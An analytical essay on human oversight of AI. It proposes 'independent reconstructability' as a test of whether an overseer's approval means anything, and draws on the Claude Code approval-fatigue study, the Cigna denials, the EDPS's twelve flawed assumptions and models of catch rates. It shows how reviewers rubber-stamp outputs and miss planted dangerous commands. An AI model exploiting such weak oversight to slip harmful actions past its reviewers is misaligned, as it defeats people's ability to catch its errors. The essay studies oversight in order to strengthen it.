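# Independent reconstructability as a test of human oversight of AI

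## Human oversight and how an approval can be empty

Human oversight of AI means making a person answerable for what an AI system does. In its most familiar form, the system proposes something, such as a loan refusal, a diagnosis or a change to a computer program, and a person called the overseer accepts, changes or rejects the proposal before it takes effect. Many laws on data protection and AI require an overseer for important decisions, and AI developers often cite the overseer's role when people worry about bias or error.

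Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, writes and runs code. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command, and the developer clicks to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. Suppose a developer's employer logs a name and a time for each approval. From the log, an auditor could tell that someone with the authority to approve did so, and how many seconds passed between clicks, but not whether the developer read the command or would have noticed a bad one.

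The 97% doesn't settle the question either, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 approved it, and in a log their approvals would look like any others. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

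This finding should be discounted somewhat because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But developers on real projects could catch dangerous commands three times as often and still miss more than half of them. Users are not passive about everything, since they reject 39% of requests when the agent presents a plan instead of a single command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", the loss of attention that comes with clicking all day.

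One way to tell a real approval from an empty one is to ask whether the overseer could have reached the decision, or justified it with reasons of their own, from the case itself and without the AI's output. "Independent reconstructability" is a descriptive label for that property, and the test has no single author or established name. A US rule on clinical software uses a similar criterion, whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives related practical advice. It warns that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput" and recommends making reviewers form an independent judgement before they see the AI's.

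### Approving a case and monitoring a system

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by how the overseer affects the decision. Some overseers are gates, because the system produces no decision without their contribution. Others are switches, because the decision goes through by default but they can stop or change it. A rule that someone must approve each payment creates a gate, while a short window in which someone may veto it creates a switch. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine. That is causally correct, but it means that making someone a gate guarantees little about how carefully they review each decision.

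They add a distinction very close to the test. Two people can hold the same position in a process, but one may form a judgement independently of the system and the other through it. A radiologist who reads a mammogram and considers the patient's history forms a view alongside the AI's flags. A surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display could not see them without it. A person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference, but the term "human in the loop" does not distinguish the two cases.

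*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for declining performance across many cases and retraining the model. The designer may do this well without being able to read a scan. The test of independent reconstructability therefore suits people who judge individual cases, and it would be a mistake to require it of everyone who oversees AI.

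Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the public-relations version of this illusion to greenwashing. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and anchoring

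Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a review that could have changed the result. The best-known example, at the large US health insurer Cigna, involves a simple matching algorithm rather than modern AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the algorithm flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match the company's list of acceptable tests, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and a spreadsheet listed each doctor's name beside a count of cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action go ahead and dismissed other claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's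 Go-Ahead*, 2025). The joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) cited a schedule that put the trial in November 2027.

One patient in the story, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test until an outside doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary. One reversal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, but it illustrates the definition because reviewing the file changed the result. Cigna's doctors presumably had the training to judge such a claim, but if the former employees are right, those doctors never saw the file. An overseer therefore needs access to the relevant information, as well as expertise, to reconstruct a decision.

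Software can invite rubber-stamping. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, but even without targets, officials with a backlog have an incentive to accept recommendations because doing so is less work.

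Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Unlike rubber-stamping, it can affect someone who is honestly trying to review the case. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes two resulting kinds of error: omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to stay aware of this tendency.

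People can also be too quick to reject an algorithm's recommendations. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes forecasting experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes then preferred human forecasts, even when the humans erred up to twice as often. So a reviewer who rejects many recommendations isn't necessarily a good one.

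Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees influences the judgement they form afterwards. (Barot uses the word differently, for a fixed opinion about the system itself.) A reviewer with automation bias stops looking for evidence, whereas an anchored reviewer may look hard but still move too little from the machine's answer. Barot discusses an experiment in which researchers gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The quality of the advice affected the quality of the diagnoses under both labels. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet reached a view of their own. If so, even a reviewer with no special faith in AI is at risk of anchoring on its answer.

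### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a version of this problem in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where automatic systems had taken over routine control. Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job is to notice when the automatic system has failed and take over.

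Operators who monitor an automated process get worse at taking over from it. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be proficient when the alarm sounds. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because this knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Manual takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

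Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." People can likewise log approvals without noticing what they are approving.

A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should base that verdict on.

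She proposes letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice. If they must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, she says it should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when that is less efficient. She also reports a study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. This is a problem for anyone who wants overseers to work through every case independently.

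Only some of this applies to office decisions. A benefits officer can spend an afternoon on a file, if the employer allows, while an operator stabilising a chemical process can't. The problems of fading skills and the impossible task apply much more closely. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's argument three decades later, concluded that the ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable.

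### What 41 policies asked of the overseer

Green surveyed 41 documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in the public sector, more than half of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that an official may depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters had recognised that an agency could escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who only clicks to approve them.

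None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the information relevant to the decision rather than depend on the algorithm. The third is the closest to independent reconstructability, but it describes how a reviewer should behave and doesn't provide a way to find out whether a particular reviewer could decide without the algorithm.

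Green's objection is that people can't perform the role these policies assign to them, and he presses it against each component:

- Authority to override doesn't help much if people override in the wrong places. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overruled algorithms that recommended release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.
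- Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.
- Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight against other considerations, without their realising it.

Bainbridge's point underlies all three. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, then put the staff in charge of quality control. Green argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

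Green also thinks the policies do harm, because they make poor algorithms look safe and shift the blame to frontline workers. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and then win public approval, before using it.

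He gives strong evidence that oversight often fails, but weaker evidence that people are incapable of it. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with laypeople, and he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. The judges also pose a problem for the test itself, because they decided on pretrial release long before they had risk scores, so they plainly can decide without one, yet their overrides still went wrong.

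### Twelve assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took up the same problem three years later. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed and pairs each with a case. Two of the assumptions concern the technology, seven concern the interaction between person and machine, and three concern how people behave.

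| Group | Flawed assumption | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| Technology | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Interaction | Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI suggested wrong mammogram readings |
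| Interaction | A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to alter its use |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
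| Interaction | Operators have workable means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Interaction | Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a system's defects | The providers of IBM Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch its errors |
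| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence-risk tool |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Behaviour | Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff issued debt notices under pressure for volume |

The cases illustrate the assumptions but don't measure how often they fail. Some also fit case-by-case approval only loosely, since a driver at highway speed isn't weighing a recommendation. The Durham case fits well because officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation. But the EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" and proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's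 recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it were running on its own.

Most of the twelve assumptions concern authority, time, tools and incentives, which even a fully capable overseer can lack. Few concern whether the overseer could have decided the case alone. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers could formally change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set targets for the number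 they issued.

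## What the test asks: reproducing, justifying or checking a decision

A person can pass the test of independent reconstructability by either reproducing a decision or justifying it. These are separate abilities, and each is easy to confuse with checking an answer that someone else has supplied.

- Reproduction means reaching an acceptable decision from the case materials without having seen the AI's output.
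- Independent justification means giving reasons for a decision that rest on the case and that the overseer did not take from the AI.
- Checking means establishing whether a proposed answer is right, when the person checking it may have been unable to find it.

Justifying a decision requires knowing what it is, so an overseer who justifies one may already have seen the AI's answer. To pass the test, their argument must still hold if everything the AI wrote is deleted from the file. Checking always starts from a proposed answer, so it is enough to pass only when it leaves the overseer with such an argument.

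### Finding an answer and recognising one

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalled a problem from a school contest he entered around 1960. He had five minutes to factor 8,051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. He was sure he had time to try every possible divisor up to about 90, the square root of 8,051, but he suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He started dividing too late and missed the problem.

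The trick is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, a² − b², equals (a − b)(a + b), so the factors are 83 and 97. Without the trick, someone who tries each prime number in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83. But if another student proposes 83 and 97, one multiplication shows whether they are right. Pomerance notes that such claims are so easy to check that mathematicians can use a factoring method without proving that it works in general. For the same reason, someone checking the factors doesn't need to know whether they came from a classmate or an AI.

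Computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described as unsolved in late November. Scientific American illustrates the difference between finding and checking an answer with an author planning a book tour. Finding flights that visit every city within a budget is hard, but if an agent proposes a route, the author only has to confirm that it includes every city and add up the fares.

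Adding up the fares would not show that the route was the cheapest, though, and many of the decisions that overseers approve are more like choosing the cheapest route than staying within a budget. A doctor who approves a treatment wants to know that it is better than the alternatives, and no simple calculation can show that.

The student who multiplies 83 by 97 also gets a complete justification, because the multiplication is a reason that depends only on the number. Checking doesn't always provide a justification, however. A mathematician who runs an AI's proof through proof-checking software can learn that the theorem is true without being able to explain any step of the proof.

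### Right answers without reasons, and reasons without the answer

A loan officer who tosses a coin will often reach the right decision but have no reasons to give for it. Enough cases will expose the coin tossing, but some bad methods take longer to detect. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a person who judges benefit claims by how neatly the applicant filled in the form might agree with a careful colleague for weeks. To expose this method, someone has to pick cases where a bad claim comes on a neat form.

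Someone who cannot give reasons for a decision may still have reached it by a good method. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why, and should not be treated like the loan officer with the coin.

Conversely, a person may be able to justify a decision they would not have reproduced. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) uses the example of Herbert, a hiring executive who offers a job to Abigail and turns down April. Suppose instead that an AI chose Abigail, and that Herbert would have chosen April if he had seen only the applications. He can still defend the AI's choice by pointing to Abigail's experience, which is on file and relevant.

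Kozlovski draws on a standard philosophical distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, which are the ones the person acted on. Herbert defends the decision with normative reasons, but his motivating reason was that the AI recommended Abigail. If he found the normative reasons in the file himself, he still meets the definition of independent justification. Justification is therefore the easier version of the test to pass, and passing it is weaker evidence of what the overseer would have done alone.

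### Conditions to fix before applying the test

Pomerance could not factor 8,051 in the time he had left, but he might well have done it in ten minutes, and a pocket calculator would have made it easy. An overseer's result depends just as much on conditions such as time and tools, so whoever applies the test has to state them.

Whoever sets the test must first decide which case materials the overseer gets. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), people who design oversight should begin by working out what reference information a judgement needs and whether the system's own record can supply it. Some errors in a document are almost impossible to detect without looking up the court judgment or paper it cites. A reviewer might therefore fail the test with the document alone but pass with access to a law library. The materials must also exclude anything the AI wrote, including summaries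 of the file.

The test should give reviewers the same time per case as the job does. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may lack the time to form a judgement that does not rest entirely on the AI's prediction. If a reviewer needs an afternoon per case and the job allows two minutes, passing the test with an afternoon per case is little evidence of the oversight that people actually get.

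Whether overseers may use tools is harder to settle, because a tool might be a second AI. Laux thinks auditing complex systems may require some AI assistance, and notes that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not specify how much overseers could use. An overseer who passes with the help of a second system has at most shown independence from the first, and even that is doubtful if the two systems have similar training data.

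The overseer can also be an institution. A ward doctor may be unable to read a scan that a specialist at the same hospital reads easily. The hospital can then reconstruct the diagnosis even though the doctor can't, but this is only useful if the doctor knows when to ask the specialist. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to be spread across people and departments, but in working through a hiring example they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

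The test should accept any acceptable decision, not only the one the AI reached. Requiring the same decision would measure agreement, and an overseer who reproduced the AI's mistakes would pass. Someone therefore has to say which decisions are acceptable. Kozlovski argues that reasons often make several options eligible without showing that one is best or that they are equally good, and borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the candidates Abigail and April would each do the job well in different ways, two competent managers could choose differently and both pass. However, the more decisions count as acceptable, the more often a random choice will produce one, so in fields like hiring an overseer's reasons should carry more weight than the result.

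Few organisations could have someone redo every case, so most would have to use a sample, and which cases it includes can determine the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers and acts alone when the set contains only one. A person decides the rest. Someone who can handle 90% of all cases might still fail on the ones the machine leaves to them, so the sample should come from those. A person who sees the machine's shortlist while deciding isn't reproducing the decision.

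Finally, a test result needs a date, because an overseer's ability to pass can change. Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills that they no longer used. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development and testing, similarly treats independence as a property of the human-machine pair that "erodes with exposure", and recommends unaided practice to protect it. A radiologist who passed the test in the year the hospital bought its AI may not pass five years later. Better tools can also enable an overseer to pass a test they would once have failed. In 1984 a Cray computer took 32 hours to factor the number 2²⁵¹ − 1, which would have taken an estimated 100 billion billion years by traditional methods.

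### Being able to decide and having decided

The test concerns an overseer's ability, which doesn't show how they handled a particular case. Someone able to decide a case may still have approved it without looking, and people sometimes reach the right answer and then abandon it because the AI disagrees. A hospital choosing who should supervise a diagnostic tool has good reason to ask about ability, but a patient whose insurer has refused a claim wants to know whether anyone considered the file.

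Baum and Laux discuss a person who watches a system attentively and deliberately doesn't intervene. This person doesn't change the output but would have stopped a defective one, and Baum and Laux think that much of effective oversight consists of this. But a colleague who is asleep also leaves the output unchanged. As long as the system makes no mistakes, nobody can tell from the decisions alone whether the person overseeing it was attentive or asleep.

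An organisation can make overseers use their ability to reproduce decisions by withholding the AI's output until they have made up their minds, which Sterz and colleagues mention as a possible remedy for anchoring. The overseer then attempts a reproduction in every case, and the organisation can record the answer.

### Explanations, override buttons, logs and reruns

In Kozlovski's retelling of Herbert's story, the company gives Herbert an accredited hiring system, and he doesn't know that it is biased against Black women. He follows its recommendation to reject April, but he can't see the reasons for it, so he can only pass on the verdict. A common remedy is explainability, meaning techniques that show people how a system reached its output, and an explanation might well have exposed the bias here. But in the original story Herbert interviewed and ranked the applicants himself, and could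 give his own reasons without a machine's help.

Independent reconstructability differs from explainability because it concerns the overseer's reasons rather than the system's. A radiologist who works with an AI that nobody understands can still read scans well, and an engineer may be able to trace every step of the AI's calculation without knowing any medicine.

Being able to override a decision is different from being able to reproduce, justify or check it. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should be able to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output. Sterz and colleagues add that this power has to be real, since a broken stop button, or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default, offers only a "pseudo-option". But even a real power to override doesn't help overseers decide when to use it.

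An audit trail records what a system did and who approved it. Sterz and colleagues count log files among the features that help people understand a system, and an investigator would want them. But a complete log can still lack evidence the decision depended on, such as a medical history that nobody uploaded.

Engineers also call a computation reproducible if running it again on the same input gives the same output. Getting the same output can help rule out tampering or random variation, but the output can still be wrong. For example, the wolf classifier could label the same photo of a husky in snow a wolf every time.

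### How published accounts of oversight compare

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about their situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: they can choose any course of action open to them and follow through.
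- Fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly.

Human oversight is effective, according to Sterz and colleagues, when the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They deliberately don't specify how much knowledge is enough, because overseers need different amounts for different systems. They also leave competence out of the definition, since they see it as something that helps people meet the four conditions. Whether an overseer must be able to decide cases alone therefore depends on the task. In medical diagnosis this ability may often be necessary, since Sterz and colleagues expect expert physicians to be better at noticing when a system is wrong.

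Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account for autonomous weapons, and it covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one of the people who design or use the system "understands or is in the position to understand" its capabilities and effects. This person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. This person can be far from the decision in time and place, so the account does not require the overseer of a particular case to be able to decide it.

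Laux sorts overseers by counterfactual influence. First-degree overseers could have made the initial output different, like a judge who considers a risk score before ruling. Second-degree overseers correct it afterwards through reviews, audits and appeals. Laux warns that both kinds may lack competence or have bad incentives, so an overseer's degree doesn't guarantee good oversight. The two kinds may also need different skills; someone auditing a hospital's AI might need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

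Baum and Laux's later division into gates and switches builds on this work, but they define a human overseer more strictly, as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to do so and to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Someone who has to click "approve" and does so without real judgement doesn't meet this definition.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices and correctly interprets it. Intervention requires an overseer who can act and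 an action that is feasible at the time. They applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

Each account can come apart from the test in both directions:

| Account | Someone who fails the test but satisfies the account | Someone who passes the test but doesn't satisfy the account |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | A worker who can stop a factory robot in time but couldn't have planned its movements | An admissions officer who can rank applicants well but uses the role to keep out people of colour |
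| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A clerk who can't judge the cases, if the system tracks the right reasons and a designer understands it and accepts responsibility | A commander who could choose targets unaided but overestimates the weapon, while the programmers who know its limits feel no responsibility |
| Laux, first-degree influence | A developer who sets the fraud score at which a bank blocks payments, and never sees a payment | A member of an appeals board who can judge a deleted post afresh, but only after its removal |
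| Baum and Laux, human overseer | An operator who can spot trouble in a fleet of warehouse robots but couldn't route the fleet by hand | A doctor who could diagnose every patient but has no means of intervening in the system |
| Gaube and colleagues | A compliance officer who orders a tool's retraining because of patient reports but can't read a scan | A radiologist who could correct every AI-written report but has no time to open them |

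Most of the people in the middle column don't judge individual cases, so the test isn't meant for them. The clerk is more worrying, because if the clerk's job is to approve or reject each case, a designer's understanding of the system won't help the clerk notice an error in a particular applicant's case.

The published idea closest to the test is Baum and Laux's distinction between judging alongside a system and judging through it. Their criterion is whether the person could in principle form the same judgement by independent means. They also say that effective oversight requires being able to assess the system at least partly independently of it. But "in principle" is a weak requirement, because a trainee who reads scans alongside an AI could meet it even if they would currently misread half the scans unaided.

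Baum and Laux are stricter in one respect. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictive models have reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The effect persists even when the clinician overrides the system. This clinician might make good decisions with the screen switched off, and so pass a test of reproduction, while sharing the system's blind spots. Baum and Laux would not count this judgement as independent, which seems right. Good decisions made without seeing the AI's output are therefore weaker evidence of independence when the overseer has learned the work from the AI.

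Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective, which call for different versions of the test. In "handover", a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In "error detection", the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them, and checking may be enough for this. In "synergy", the person intervenes on wrong outputs and relies on right ones well enough that person and AI together do better than either alone. Although they rank handover as the least demanding, it most clearly requires reproduction, because once the AI has stopped producing answers, the overseer has nothing to check and has to decide the case alone.

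## Does oversight require the ability to decide without the AI?

For overseers who judge individual cases, there is a short argument that it does:

1. Oversight must be able to change the result when the AI is wrong.
2. To do this reliably, the overseer must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.
3. Telling them apart takes evidence about the answer that does not come from the AI.
4. So the overseer must be able to reconstruct the decision.

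The first two premises closely match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access.

The last step is the weakest, because it can be much easier to get evidence that an answer is wrong than to find the right one. Suppose an AI prescribes penicillin and a nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it. The nurse can reject the prescription for a reason that doesn't depend on the AI, but may be unable to choose a better drug.

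### What an approval is worth

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong, and an overseer reviews them all. The overseer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct. Their false override rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. If the false override rate is 2%, they reject 19 of the 950 right outputs and approve the other 931. The value of their approvals then depends on the catch rate:

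| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors approved | All approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 941 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5 | 45 | 976 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 1 | 49 | 980 | 5.0% |

Before the review, 5% of the outputs were wrong. In the last row, the catch rate equals the false override rate, so 5% of the approved outputs are still wrong.

In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate, then:

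share of approvals that are wrong = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

When c equals f, the factors (1 − c) and (1 − f) cancel, which leaves e. An approval therefore carries information only if the overseer approves right and wrong outputs at different rates. Someone who decides each case by coin toss will catch about half the errors, but their approvals carry no information because they also reject about half of the right outputs.

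In the simpler odds form of the formula, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f). In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of the harmless ones, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users reject prompts, an approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only 11%.

An organisation can't work out the value of its approvals from the rejection rate alone. The overseer with the 80% catch rate rejects 59 outputs, but someone who rejected 59 at random would catch about three errors, and the outputs they approved would be no more likely to be correct than unreviewed ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining rejection and correction rates with qualitative reviews of cases, since a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight.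 To estimate c and f, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, for example because they planted the mistakes.

Even experts can miss many of an AI's errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, though the vendor stands to benefit from that conclusion.

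An overseer's approval can be informative even if they aren't fully independent of the AI. They might usually go along with it, but object to its errors a little more often than to its right answers. Philosophers have debated a similar question about experts who agree with each other. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, holds that a second opinion can add something even when it depends on the first.

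### When the overseer and the AI make the same mistakes

An overseer who catches 80% of mistakes in general may catch far fewer of the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a model from research on software reliability, which applies whenever one party produces something and another checks it:

rate of errors that get through = (error rate × miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the AI tends to make errors in the cases where the overseer tends to miss them.

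Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard, and that the AI makes 40 of its 50 errors on those. The overseer misses 60% of errors in hard cases and 10% in easy ones, an average of 20% across all 1,000 cases. If the AI's errors were spread evenly across the cases, the overseer would miss 10 of them. But the overseer misses 24 of the 40 errors in hard cases and one of the 10 in easy cases, for a total of 25. The overseer therefore catches only 50% of the AI's errors, and about 2.6% of the approvals are wrong instead of 1.1%.

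A human reviewer and an AI are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a classic experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Reviewers can also share more of the AI's errors if they anchor on its answer.

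But people and AI systems learn in different ways, and if their errors differ, each can correct the other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) discusses a study in which orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays. Alone, the orthopaedists were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%. After seeing the AI's answers, the orthopaedists were right 88% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute the gain to largely uncorrelated errors.

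### Institutions can see what a reviewer cannot

An analyst with a month of data can see that a system refuses loans to applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as to equally qualified applicants from another, but someone who reviews a single refusal can't. Gaube and colleagues call the analyst's work systemic oversight. Baum and Laux think that a person who can genuinely monitor a system without approving each decision may oversee it better than someone who approves every decision as a formality.

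This is a good objection to the first premise if "the result" means the result in each case. An institution can satisfy a looser version of the premise by changing later results, without anyone judging every case. But the analyst's data will show a problem only if someone finds out which decisions were wrong, or at least which ones look suspicious. Sometimes events or an appeal will reveal this. Otherwise, someone has to decide a sample of cases without the AI.

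Institutional monitoring also comes too late for the people whose cases produced the data. That may be acceptable for a film recommendation or a refund the company can pay next month, but not for a fatal prescription. Rare errors may never show up in the statistics.

### Relying on a track record

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that a user should defer to an AI that reliably outperforms them, replacing their own reasons with its verdict instead of checking each output. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the user on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 83% of cases. A user who knows nothing more about the question should therefore side with the AI, even if they can't tell which of its outputs are right.

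Lange calls this view AI preemptionism and rejects it, partly because the AI may not have considered everything that the user knows. Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
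- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

A user can recognise the first three without being able to decide the case. Recognising the fourth requires some knowledge of the case, such as the nurse's knowledge of the allergy, but much less than a full reconstruction would.

A good track record can justify using the AI's answers, but not counting a reviewer's approvals as an extra safeguard. A reviewer who always defers catches none of the AI's errors and overrides none of its correct answers. An organisation that trusts the record enough to accept this could save money by removing the reviewer.

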